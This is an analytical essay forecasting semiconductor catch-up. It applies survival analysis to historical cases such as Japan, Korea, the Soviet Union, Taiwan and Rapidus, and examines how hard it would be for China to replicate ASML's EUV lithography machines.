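Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2 nm logic chips in Hokkaido. Japanese firms' best logic process was then about 40 nm, a level TSMC had reached in 2008. Rapidus took its process from IBM and can buy EUV machines. TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026) puts the government's support at about 2.4 trillion yen (roughly $15 billion).

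Rapidus opened a pilot line in April 2025 and soon had a working 2 nm test transistor. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* counted 60 potential customers, but none that had committed to a large order. In November, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) described trouble combining the transistors into SRAM, the fast memory built into every processor.

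On 3 December 2026 Rapidus postponed production of its high-performance chips for AI data centres. According to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, these will start production in the year to March 2029 or later, while some other chips are still due by March 2028. Rapidus says its potential customers have raised their requirements. 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), which relays the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, adds that the company has problems achieving stable mass production and is behind schedule in improving its memory cells.

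TSMC has been making 2 nm chips steadily for Apple since the summer of 2026, by the same account. Even if Rapidus meets its schedule, it will be more than a year behind with its simpler chips and nearly two years or more behind with its AI chips. Even so, its lag would have fallen from 14 years in 2022 to about two in 2028, an s of 3. SMIC advanced at a similar pace when it started with other firms' processes, then fell behind when it had to develop its own.

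### Why famous successes make the wait look short

The curriculum expert's figures show how much leaving out the failures changes the estimate. Suppose the teams that finished took between seven and ten years, spread evenly. Half of them finished within eight and a half years, so someone who knew only about those teams would call that the typical time. If we include the 40 percent that gave up, it takes nine and a half years for half of all teams to finish. A new team also has a 40 percent risk of never finishing.

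Theories of catching up can have the same bias. Shin builds on the work of the economist Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied how Germany and Russia industrialised in the 19th century. Shin acknowledges that this framework cannot explain failed attempts, because Gerschenkron derived it from latecomers that succeeded. A feature that successful countries share, such as heavy state lending, may be just as common among those that failed.

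A forecaster who looks only at memory chips because they offer the clearest examples of catching up also introduces selection bias. Market leadership changed twice in memory, while Shin found no change in microprocessors in more than four decades.

Some failures are left out of the past cases because it is unclear whether the state was trying to catch up. Malaysia has assembled chips since 1971, and a 1986 plan named semiconductors a strategic industry. The government later backed two chip factories, but Rasiah and colleagues report that Malaysia's assembly plants still imported almost all their wafers in about 2007. They also find that the 1986 plan set no targets for systematic catch-up. That is a good reason to leave Malaysia out of a class of determined states, but if it had succeeded, historians would probably now describe the 1986 plan as the start of a determined push.

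### The cases side by side

The table below leaves out Malaysia and counts each country's effort in each product as a separate case. "Entry" means the first work on integrated circuits or the first foreign chip plant, and several of the entry dates are approximate. "Parity" means reaching the leaders' level in volume production, except for Japan, where it means taking the lead in sales of the 64K chip.

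| Case | Entry | Major push | Parity | Foreign machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1960 | 1962 | not reached by 1991 | embargo, some smuggled |
| Japan, memory | 1960 | 1976 | 1981 | open |
| South Korea, memory | 1965 | 1983 | 1992 | open |
| Taiwan, logic | 1966 | 1976 | 2018 (2001 by node name) | open |
| Siemens–Philips, memory | 1965 | 1984 | not reached by 1990 | open |
| East Germany, memory | 1961 | 1977 | not reached by 1990 | embargo, some smuggled |
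| China, logic | 1965 | 2014 | not reached by 2026 | mostly open until 2019, then restricted |
| Rapidus, logic | 2022 | 2022 | not reached by 2026 | open |

Almost every row involves a judgement. Rasiah and colleagues, for example, say that Samsung reached the frontier in DRAM in 1984. Korea was then still four years behind in volume production. Using their date, Korea would have taken one year from the major push to catch up, instead of nine.

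The eight cases are also not independent, so they provide less information than eight separate experiments would. In the late 1980s, Korea, Siemens and Philips were all trying to catch up with the same Japanese firms, and a boom in memory prices or a change in American trade policy affected all three. East Germany and the Soviet Union depended on the same restricted trade.

### Counting the efforts that did not finish

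Five of the eight cases are censored, meaning they had not reached parity when they ended or when observation stopped. Leaving them out makes catching up look faster than it is. Counting the Soviet Union's 29 years as the time it took to reach parity would also be wrong, because it still had not reached parity in 1991.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, keeps what is known about each case. The Soviet Union counts as an effort still short of parity for 29 years and then drops out of the calculation. Each time a case succeeds, the method multiplies the share still short of parity by

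(n − 1) / n,

where n is the number of cases still under observation just before the success. The following calculation is an illustration on a handful of cases and starts each clock at the major push.

| Years since push | What happens | Cases under observation (n) | Share still short of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Rapidus: observation stops | 8 | 100% |
| 5 | Japan reaches parity | 7 | 6/7 = 86% |
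| 6 | Siemens–Philips ends | 6 | 86% |
| 9 | South Korea reaches parity | 5 | 86% × 4/5 = 69% |
| 12 | China: observation stops | 4 | 69% |
| 13 | East Germany ends | 3 | 69% |
| 29 | Soviet Union ends | 2 | 69% |
| 42 | Taiwan reaches parity | 1 | 0% |

The median is the time at which the share falls to half or below. Here it is 42 years, the time Taiwan took. If TSMC's 130 nm process of 2001 counts as parity, the median drops to 25 years. If Taiwan's push is also dated from TSMC's founding in 1987, the median drops to 14 years.

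| Median years to parity | From entry | From major push |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, Taiwan level in 2018 | 52 | 42 |
| All cases, Taiwan level in 2001 | 35 | 25 |
| Successes only | 27 | 9 |

Excluding the failed cases shortens the median time from the major push to catching up by at least 16 years. Measuring from the push instead of from entry shortens the median by 10 to 18 years. Someone could honestly cite nine years to argue that export controls delay a state only briefly, or 52 to argue that they delay it for a long time.

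The estimated chance of success within ten years of a major push is more stable, at 31 percent under every choice about Taiwan. Adding Malaysia lowers it to 27 percent, and treating the Megaproject as a success in its sixth year raises it to 43 percent. With so few cases, though, a standard 95 percent interval around the 31 percent runs from about 9 to 79 percent.

Kaplan–Meier also assumes that cases drop out for reasons unrelated to their prospects. This is roughly true for Rapidus and China, whose efforts are still under way, but doubtful for Siemens and Philips, which stopped partly because the work was going badly. If we assume instead that the Megaproject, East Germany and the Soviet Union would never have reached parity, the estimated chance of success within ten years barely changes, to 29 percent. But more than half of the efforts would still be short of parity after 42 years, so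 there is no median time to parity.

Kahneman and Tversky's last step can now be applied to China. The government's plans of 2014 and 2015 aimed to reach the leading international level by 2030, 16 years after the push began. The class average can't be calculated while some cases are unfinished, so the median is used instead. If ρ for such plans is 0.3, which is a guess, a class median of 25 years gives a forecast of 25 + 0.3 × (16 − 25), or about 22 years, which means 2036. A median of 42 years gives about 34 years, or 2048. The two forecasts differ only because the median depends on when Taiwan is counted as having caught up with Intel.

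### With and without foreign machines

The three states in the table that succeeded all had open access, meaning they could buy the best foreign machines. China's record can be split into five years of open access from 2014 and seven years of restricted access from 2019. With open access, the survival estimate gives a median of nine years to catch up and a 60 percent chance of doing so within ten.

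The nine-year figure comes from Korea, and both quick successes were in memory. Taiwan had the same access but took decades to catch up in logic. A state that wants to make leading processors should not expect to match Korea's time just because it can buy the machines. Rapidus's difficulties with a purchased process are another reason for caution.

No state has reached parity in volume production without open access to foreign machines. The Soviet Union may have come close to parity with its 64K memory of 1979, but only by the weaker measure of a first working chip.

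The restricted group consists of the Soviet Union for 29 years, East Germany for 13 and China for seven, a total of 49 years of trying without success. These years set a minimum wait for each country, and they can also be used to test estimates of the median wait. If a state had the same chance r of reaching parity every year, the chance of seeing no success in 49 years would be e^(−49r), and the median wait would be 0.69 / r years.

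| If the true median wait were | Chance of no success in 49 years of trying |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.1% |
| 9 years | 2% |
| 20 years | 18% |
| 40 years | 43% |

The record is therefore strong evidence against a wait as short as Korea's, but it is little help in choosing between 20 years and 40. Even the first conclusion is weaker than it looks from the table. A state is much less likely to reach parity in its second year than in its fifteenth, so China's seven years under restrictions provide little evidence. The 49 years also don't separate the effects of the embargo from those of central planning, because both finished cases combined the two. China is the first large test of restrictions on a country with competing private firms, and it had bought foreign machines for years before it lost access to the best of them.

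Restricted states have done much better at reaching fixed targets. The Soviet Union delivered its versions of American microprocessors four to seven years after the originals, East Germany had its megabit sample after three to four years, and SMIC reached volume production at 7 nm five years after TSMC. Selection bias makes these figures somewhat too low, because the CIA could measure a lag only for chips that the Soviet Union eventually made. Still, they support a rough estimate that a determined state under restrictions reaches a given level four to seven years after the leader, at least in small quantities.

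That estimate assumes the state has some foreign machines, since all three countries had either smuggled them in or bought them before the rules tightened. No state has come near the frontier using only machines it built itself. For a state limited to such machines, four to seven years is best read as a minimum, and the past cases give no basis for choosing between 15 years and 50.

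## Why EUV-era processes may not follow the precedents

Every state that has reached parity in volume production could buy the best machines available at the time. For chips at 5 nm and below, the most important machine is the EUV lithography scanner, which only ASML sells. How far the precedents still apply depends on how hard that scanner is to copy and which of the earlier advantages a state trying to catch up still has.

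### Inside an EUV machine

EUV light comes from molten tin. A nozzle shoots 50,000 droplets, each about 30 micrometres wide, into a vacuum chamber every second. ASML gives their speed as 70 metres per second, so they are 1.4 mm apart. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet. A stronger pulse then heats it to about 500,000 K and turns it into plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost some of their electrons. The plasma emits a broad range of radiation, as Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* explains, and the machine can use only the part near 13.5 nm.

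The hard part is producing enough EUV light, hour after hour. The laser comes from TRUMPF of Germany and amplifies a beam of a few watts by a factor of more than 10,000 in five stages. Its successor has over 450,000 parts and weighs more than 20 tons, according to Defense and Munitions' *ASML honors TRUMPF for new EUV laser*. Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013, developed the rest of the source. Making a little EUV light is much easier. The materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho points out in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that a South Korean equipment maker has also built a source and printed a pattern with it, which means little for commercial production.

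A curved mirror called the collector sits close to the exploding tin and gathers the light, and any tin that lands on it makes it reflect less. VerWey (2024) reports in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that European researchers were trying to build debris-free sources as early as the mid-1990s. More mirrors shape the beam and project the pattern, because glass lenses would absorb the light. Each mirror carries a stack of thin layers, and its shape must be accurate to within about an angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre. Zeiss of Germany supplies all the optics.

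Even these mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of the light, so after eleven reflections about 2 percent is left (0.7¹¹). If a follower's mirrors each reflected 65 percent, less than 1 percent would arrive, and the follower would need a light source more than twice as powerful as ASML's to make up for it. Real machines lose more light than this calculation suggests. Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) cites an estimate by ASML and Cymer that printing 100 wafers an hour takes more than 200 W from the source, of which about 0.55 W reaches the wafer.

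Air absorbs EUV too, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, and wafers have to enter and leave without breaking that vacuum. The Dutch firm VDL supplies the robotic arms that handle the wafers and the vessel around the light source.

The mask is also a mirror, with the chip's pattern on top. Its coating needs almost atomic precision, and the mask can have hardly any defects, because a defect would appear on every chip. Two Japanese firms, AGC and Hoya, supply the blank masks, and KLA of the United States and Lasertec of Japan make the machines that inspect them. An ASML team in Connecticut builds the mechanism that holds the mask and moves it with extreme acceleration during exposure.

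EUV resist was difficult to develop because an EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm one. The same dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons, so random variation in where they land matters more. A more sensitive resist needs less light, but fewer photons then form each line, which makes its edges rougher. The main suppliers are Japanese companies such as JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo.

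An EUV machine's wafer stage has to place each wafer to within a nanometre while moving fast. It checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, which names VDL as the key supplier. By VerWey's count, 5,000 suppliers provide about 100,000 parts for the machine, and ASML makes only 15 percent of it in-house.

### Twenty-two years from consortium to product

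Researchers in Japan and the United States proposed printing chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the 1980s, but few people believed it would work. The effort to turn the idea into a product began in 1997, when Intel led the founding of EUV LLC, a consortium that paid American government laboratories to do the research.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1997 | EUV LLC commits $250 million to the laboratories |
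| 1999 | ASML joins |
| 2006 | ASML ships demonstration tools to research centres in Belgium and New York State |
| 2010 | ASML ships its first preproduction machine, to Samsung |
| 2012 | Intel, Samsung and TSMC agree to invest in ASML |
| 2017 | ASML ships its first machine for high-volume production |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC use EUV in commercial 7 nm chips |
| 2020 | TSMC uses it for 5 nm |

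VerWey dates ASML's first EUV production system to 2013 instead of 2017. ASML did ship a machine it called a production system in 2013, but no leading factory was ready to use EUV in volume until 2019.

EUV LLC had hoped to put a machine in a factory in 2004, after seven years, but it took 22. Much of the delay was technical. In 2005 researchers were still struggling with the light source, the masks, the mirrors and the resist, and one conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. But EUV also became less urgent as engineers kept finding ways to extend DUV, and a slump in chip sales after 2001 cut research budgets. A state in a hurry would not have to repeat the delay caused by low urgency and budget cuts, though nobody seems to have worked out how many of the 22 years that accounts for.

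The light source was the last major obstacle. ASML's 2010 machines had sources of about 10 W, enough for five wafers an hour if output rises in proportion to light. By 2017 sources had reached about 250 W, enough for a factory to make money. In 2026 ASML demonstrated 1,000 W. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* reports that the new source hits each droplet with three pulses instead of two and doubles the number of droplets to 100,000 a second. It is still years from sale. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML sees a clear path to 1,500 W.

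ASML was short of cash in 2012, just as customers were testing its first EUV machines, so it sold them shares and asked them to fund the research. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. ASML then offered to buy Cymer for $2.5 billion to speed up work on the EUV light source.

### Why Nikon and Canon gave up

Nikon built a better stepper than GCA's within five years of its first stepper order. It had no such success with EUV, even though it and Canon led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s and could buy whatever parts they needed.

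Canon and Nikon had both put much of their money into other technologies. Canon worked on a form of X-ray lithography until 2001 and Nikon on electron beams until 2005. The US government also stopped EUV LLC from licensing its results to Japanese toolmakers. ASML gained access by promising to build a factory in the United States, share its research and buy 55 percent of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers. In 2001 ASML bought SVG, the American company that had usually supplied Intel's lithography machines, which put it in a good position to win Intel's orders.

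Canon stopped developing EUV machines in 2009. Nikon reported in 2007 that it was about to ship two, but it gave up in 2011 because the costs had risen too far. Their failure is good evidence that Nikon's quick success with steppers in the early 1980s does not carry over to EUV, since Nikon failed despite three more decades of experience. It is weaker evidence about what a state can do, because a government that wants the machine for security reasons can keep paying after a company would no longer expect to earn its money back.

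### The old advantages, one by one

South Korea was already a major memory producer when it imported 97 percent of its chipmaking equipment. A state on good terms with the United States and the Netherlands can still catch up by importing equipment, as Japan's Rapidus is trying to do. China cannot buy an EUV machine, so it has to build one as well as learn to use it. None of the countries that caught up had to do both at once. Japan built its own steppers, but its chipmakers could buy American ones in the meantime.

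Korean firms could choose between Japanese and American suppliers when they were catching up. As late as 2000, Nikon, ASML, Canon and SVG all sold lithography machines. Only ASML sells EUV machines, so the Dutch government can keep a country from buying them by refusing an export licence. ASML also owns the light-source maker Cymer and almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its EUV optics, and its contracts bar core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. Several firms still compete to supply masks, resist and inspection tools, but nearly all of them are in the United States, Japan and Europe.

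A follower without access to these suppliers has to replace all of them, and can't finish the machine until the slowest replacement is ready. The AI Futures Project reports that Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of China's market for the resists used with two common DUV wavelengths, and have barely begun work on EUV resist. Export controls on etching, deposition and measuring tools could also leave China without a factory good enough to test an EUV machine in.

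Companies in allied countries can still license chip technology. Samsung bought its first memory designs from Micron, which needed the money, and Rapidus got its 2 nm process from IBM. EUV lithography machines are different, because Washington withheld EUV LLC's results even from Japan, an ally, and ASML, as a monopolist, has no reason to license its technology to a competitor.

Chip plants and the machines in them have become far more expensive. In 1979 Japan's whole chip industry invested $420 million in its factories. The plant that Hua Hong began in 1996 had a budget of $1.15 billion, in the late 2010s TSMC planned to spend about $15 billion on its newest factory, and a leading plant now costs $20 billion or more. Newer plants also make more wafers, so the cost per wafer has risen less steeply. ASML and Nikon quoted $15–20 million for an EUV machine in 2001. The price was $120 million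 by 2010, and ASML's newest model, which can print finer patterns, costs $350 million. Samsung's losses on chips up to 1986, which put the company at risk, were equal to the price of about two of these newest machines after adjusting for inflation.

As costs rose, companies dropped out. About two dozen made logic chips at the 130 nm node in the early 2000s. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced ones in volume. GlobalFoundries was planning to adopt EUV in 2017, but it abandoned its 7 nm process the next year. Such costs rule out most companies and small countries, but not China, whose national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) for its third phase alone, with a focus on lithography.

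Memory chips are still standardised, but the leading DRAM makers now use EUV for some layers, so even the product in which Japan and Korea caught up requires the machine that is hardest to obtain. Logic chips may be less of a problem than they were for Korean firms, because a state that mainly wants chips for its own data centres can settle on a few designs and keep making them for years.

Export sales gave Samsung the volume it needed to lower its costs, starting with 64K chips for the American market. China needs foreign buyers less because its home market is so large, and SMIC already earns most of its revenue there. A smaller country under sanctions would not have a home market large enough to replace exports.

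For Japan or another American ally, the main change since the 1980s is cost, and Rapidus's delays suggest that access to machines and licences is still not enough to catch up. China has lost access to the machines, rival suppliers and willing licensors together, because the same few governments control all three.

### Does complexity make copying harder?

Gerschenkron, the economist Shin drew on, argued that latecomers have an advantage because they can adopt what others have already developed. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) argues that this advantage has shrunk because technology has become so complex. The paper is about weapons, but most of its argument could apply to a lithography machine.

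The argument starts with the number of parts. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts may be incompatible, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts, from about 45,000 pairs among 300 parts to 45 billion among 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but the work of making everything function together still grows faster than the number of parts. In the earlier example of an EUV machine's mirrors and light source, a small weakness in one part makes another much harder to build.

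Because of this complexity, they argue, a country needs an advanced industry of its own before it can use what it copies. In the First World War, the carmaker Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting to make them. Modern military engines need machine tools more precise than any that commercial firms own. Soviet spies once learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. (The Soviet Union later bought suitable ones from a Japanese company, in breach of CoCom's rules.)

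Their other main premise is that the know-how has become tacit and spread across whole organisations. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, an early stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35, so a spy or defector can bring only a fraction of what is needed. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. The United States spent ten years and over $90 million relearning how to make a material for its nuclear warheads, because most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left. ASML's chief executive told Nikkei Asia that most of the people who worked on the light source don't know how the optics work.

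Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years despite limited access to British know-how. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its hackers stole American designs, and it bought Russian engines and hired Western engineers. Even so, the J-20 did not enter service until 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, and its engines were still inferior.

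Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, questions the comparison between the Dreadnought and stealth in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He argues that the Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. He thinks precision-guided weapons are a better modern parallel, and China has been more successful with those. If he is right, Germany was fast and China slow more because the technologies were of different kinds than because of a change over time. But EUV machines also required a great deal of new research, which makes them more like the stealth fighter, so his objection gives little reason to expect that they can be copied quickly.

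Farley also notes that Gilli and Gilli leave out export controls and patents. China may have struggled with engines partly because nobody would sell it the best ones. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that China lagged in several key technologies for modern fighters besides stealth, including engines and software. That shows the problem was broad, but not how much of it came from complexity and how much from restricted access, since other countries restricted all of these technologies.

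In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said political scientists most often object that a country with enough will finds a way. He answered that China had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on it in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. Later events gave the objection more support. In December 2024 two new tailless Chinese stealth aircraft appeared in public, and Erickson (2024) calls one of the designs unprecedented. They were prototypes, and seeing a prototype fly reveals little about its engines or software, but China was evidently no longer just copying the F-22.

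*The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid 2017), a study of patents, contradicts the common view that special features of the defence industry keep its technology from spreading. Patents are a weak test of Gilli and Gilli's claim, because they contain only what inventors could write down.

Rising complexity alone cannot explain how long states have taken to catch up in chipmaking. Chips grew more complex every year, yet Samsung started in 1983 and caught up in nine years, while the Soviet Union started with much simpler chips and still had not caught up after 29. Samsung bought machines in which other firms had already solved many of the hardest problems. Complexity is therefore a much stronger reason to expect slow progress from a state that has to build its own scanner than from one that can buy one.

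A country that is catching up may need no longer than the leader did. The American F-22 and the Chinese J-20 each took about twenty years from the start of the project to service, which suggests that imitation saved China little time, though it caused no delay. On that evidence, a country copying ASML should expect to need roughly as long as ASML did.

Catching up should be easier with scanners than with fighter aircraft in one respect. A small weakness can make a fighter useless because it has to defeat an enemy that is trying to defeat it. A lithography machine that prints a third as many wafers an hour as ASML's is a commercial failure, but a state can build three to get the same output. Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, told Nikkei Asia that China's machines were highly unlikely to compete with ASML's but could be good enough for China.

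### What could make catching up faster

Knowing that EUV works, and how, should save a follower time. In 1997 an American industry group ranked it fourth among the possible successors to DUV, and companies spent years on the alternatives. ASML tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin. These detours are well documented, so a follower can avoid them. It is unclear how much time this would save, because most of the years after 2006 went into making a known design powerful and reliable enough.

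A follower can also read the published research. VerWey counts 1,035 publications cited in the standard technical history of EUV, and a wider search yields an average of 248 a year from 1997 to 2017, or more than 5,000 in all. But comparatively few publications cover the light source, which was the hardest part. VerWey suggests that the companies developing it kept their results secret. Published work therefore helps a follower much more with masks, mirrors and resist than with the light source.

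There is better evidence that hiring engineers helps. Hired engineers took SMIC to within two years of the frontier, and people in China's EUV project have said that their prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. In a 2021 survey, seven industry experts rated skilled people as the most important bottleneck for China's toolmakers, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to inspection equipment combined. Whether hiring can supply all the expertise needed for a complete scanner remains untested. SMIC needed people who had run a process, and many firms employed them. Besides former ASML employees, a scanner needs people from Zeiss, TRUMPF and many smaller suppliers, each of whom knows only one part of the machine.

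China's government can promise toolmakers money and customers that ASML's suppliers could not count on. VerWey estimates that a research programme on this scale needs $200–300 million a year for five to ten years, which is small beside the Chinese fund. But guaranteed demand has a mixed record. The Chinese state funded a plant for Huajing that stood almost empty, and Soviet plants with assured military orders had poor yields. Toolmakers also need factories willing to test their machines. Nikkei Asia found that SMIC and CXMT were testing Chinese equipment in general and accepting significant yield losses. This is evidence that state pressure can make chipmakers willing to test domestic tools, though it does not yet show that such pressure can produce an EUV machine.

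There is some evidence that the leader is slowing, which would also help a follower catch up. TSMC took two years to go from 7 nm to 5 nm but about three to go from 3 nm to 2 nm. A slower leader is easier to match, but this doesn't help a follower reach a fixed level of technology. ASML shows little sign of slowing, having raised the power of its EUV light sources from 250 W to 1,000 W in nine years.

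Some groups hope to avoid ASML's light source. A team at Tsinghua University wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, and an American company, xLight, is developing a different kind of accelerator for the same purpose. If this worked, a follower would not need to master the tin droplets, but it would still need the mirrors, masks, resist and stages. No one has yet run a chip factory on such a source, so this is only a plausible shortcut.

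AI could speed up almost every stage of the work. AI agents can already help write the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine depends on. The AI Futures Project also expects better simulations and automated laboratories to reduce the number of physical experiments or speed them up. Gilli and Gilli thought AI could only complement human intuition, but they wrote before coding agents existed.

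How much time AI saves depends on how much of the work still has to happen in the physical world. Suppose a project would take 20 years, with eight spent on design, software and analysis and 12 on building and testing hardware. If AI makes the design, software and analysis five times faster, the project takes 13.6 years. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take 12 years, unless AI also sped up the tests. ASML can use the same tools, which matters for predicting when China will reach parity but not when it will have a working machine. Nobody has yet published a measurement of how much AI has shortened the development of any lithography machine. One way to measure this would be to compare how long each round of changes to a Chinese prototype took before and after its engineers began using AI agents.

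## Forecasts built on ASML's own history

Only ASML has turned EUV lithography into a product, so the time it took is an obvious starting point for estimating how long China will need. In June 2026 Low, Turner and Dean based a forecast on it for the AI Futures Project. They estimated when Chinese immersion DUV machines good enough for 7 nm chips, and Chinese EUV machines good enough for 5 nm chips, would enter large-scale commercial use. A machine that has produced only light, or only a few working chips in a laboratory, does not count.

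### Eight sums

The forecast uses two methods. The industry method counts the years from the global industry's first work on a technology to its commercial use, then adds them to the year China began. The product method finds the ASML machine that China's best machine most resembles and adds the years ASML needed from there. Each method gives an early and a late date because the starting points are debatable.

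For DUV, the industry method relies on Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's main maker of lithography machines. The earliest DUV machines, called KrF machines after the krypton fluoride in their lasers, used a longer wavelength than today's immersion machines. For DUV, the product method starts from a 28 nm prototype by Yuliangsheng, a newer firm linked to Huawei. For EUV, it starts from a Chinese prototype that Reuters described in December 2025.

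| Goal and method | Leader's dates | Years | China's starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV, industry | first DUV research machine 1988, TSMC's 7 nm chips 2018 | 30 | SMEE founded, 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm DUV, industry | ASML's first KrF machine 1991, TSMC's 7 nm chips 2018 | 27 | SMEE's first KrF machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV, product | similar machine 2007, first 7 nm-capable machine 2015 | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
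| 7 nm DUV, product | similar machine 2007, TSMC's 7 nm chips 2018 | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry | consortium 1997, TSMC's 5 nm chips 2020 | 23 | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry | consortium 1997, TSMC's 5 nm chips 2020 | 23 | Huawei's push into equipment, 2021 | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV, product | demonstration machine 2008, TSMC's 5 nm chips 2020 | 12 | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
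| 5 nm EUV, product | demonstration machine 2006, TSMC's 5 nm chips 2020 | 14 | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

Low, Turner and Dean treat the midpoint of each range as their median. The two midpoints are 2035 and 2034–35 for DUV, and 2041 and 2038 for EUV. They conclude that anyone who expects either kind of machine in the 2020s needs a strong justification.

The 2033 result is the date a suitable machine is sold, whereas the other seven are dates for producing chips. It is still defensible, because although TSMC needed three years after 2015 to bring a 7 nm process into production, SMIC already runs one on imported ASML machines and would only have to adapt it to Chinese ones.

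### A follower at the leader's pace

All eight sums have the same form:

forecast = year China reached a stage + (year the leader reached the goal − year the leader reached that stage).

Moving the terms around gives

forecast = year the leader reached the goal + China's lag at that stage.

Both methods assume a constant lag (s = 1). Yuliangsheng's prototype came 18 years after the ASML machine it resembles, so the forecast is that China will make 7 nm chips on its own machines in 2036, 18 years after TSMC made them. The assumed lags in the table range from 14 to 24 years.

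If a country moves at s times the leader's pace, the leader's years are divided by s before they are added. At South Korea's average pace of 1.5 in memory chips, the product method would put commercial EUV in 2033 or 2034 instead of 2037 to 2039. At a pace of 0.8, the method would put it between 2040 and about 2042.

The matches in the table also give a rough estimate of China's pace in lithography. SMEE reached ASML's 1991 level in 2011, and Yuliangsheng reached the 2007 level in 2025. China therefore covered 16 years of ASML's progress in 14 years, an s of about 1.1. Counting from SMEE's founding, it covered 19 years of progress in 23, an s of about 0.8. The higher figure slightly overstates China's pace, because it starts from a machine that SMEE had sold and ends with one that a customer was still testing. So an s of 1 is a reasonable guess for China, although it would have been a poor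 one for Korea.

### Would it have predicted Japan and South Korea?

Low, Turner and Dean did not test their methods on earlier cases. The calculation below is new and uses the dates already given for each case. It dates Japan's first volume production of the 64K chip to 1980, when the leaders began theirs, because Japanese firms were ahead in that generation.

| Case | Leader's time | Added to | Sum gives | What happened |
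|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 64K DRAM | 1970–80, 10 years | NEC's first DRAM, 1971 | 1981 | 1980 |
| Japan, 64K DRAM | 1970–80, 10 years | VLSI project, 1976 | 1986 | 1980 |
| Samsung, 64K DRAM | 1970–80, 10 years | decision to invest, 1983 | 1993 | 1984 |
| Samsung, 16M DRAM | 1970–92, 22 years | decision to invest, 1983 | 2005 | 1992 |
| Samsung, 16M DRAM | 1980–92, 12 years | its own 64K chip, 1984 | 1996 | 1992 |
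| Nikon, fivefold stepper | 1978–83, 5 years | its first commercial stepper, 1980 | 1985 | 1981 |
| SMIC, 28 nm | 2004–11, 7 years | its own 90 nm process, 2006 | 2013 | 2015 |
| SMIC, 7 nm | 2015–18, 3 years | its own 14 nm process, 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
| Nikon, EUV | 2006–19, 13 years | its first machines, about 2007 | about 2020 | gave up in 2011 |

The industry method would have been wrong for Samsung by nine years for the 64K chip and 13 years for the 16M. (Shin dates the 16M chip to 1991, but using that date leaves the error the same, because the prediction and the outcome both move by a year.) The method assumes a newcomer repeats every stage the pioneers went through, but Samsung skipped three generations of DRAM and began with a licensed design. Chinese toolmakers may skip stages too. Yuliangsheng was founded only in 2022 and was testing an immersion machine three years later, so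 it is odd to measure its progress from 2002 or 2011.

The product method was more accurate. Its predictions were one to four years too late for the followers that caught up, and one to two years too early for SMIC. These errors are partly built in, because the method assumes that the lag stays constant. It therefore misses every case in which the lag closes, and it could never have predicted that Japan would take the lead.

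Only the two Nikon rows concern lithography machines. Nikon beat the prediction for steppers by four years but never sold an EUV machine. China's toolmakers have weaker optics than Nikon had in either case, but their sponsor is less likely to give up over the cost. Judging by this record, the product method could easily be off by four years even if the Chinese effort succeeds, and we can't tell whether its forecast is too early or too late.

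### Objections

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site thought the forecast's late dates were too early, because a single example cannot rule out the possibility that China never succeeds. Low, Turner and Dean acknowledge in the forecast that ASML is the only example for EUV. They considered a wider class of complex technologies, found it too vague, and offer their dates as a baseline for others to adjust. That is fair for a baseline, but it doesn't address the possibility that China never succeeds. Three companies tried to sell EUV machines and only ASML succeeded, so a forecast based on its history alone has the same survivorship bias as one based on Japan and Korea alone.

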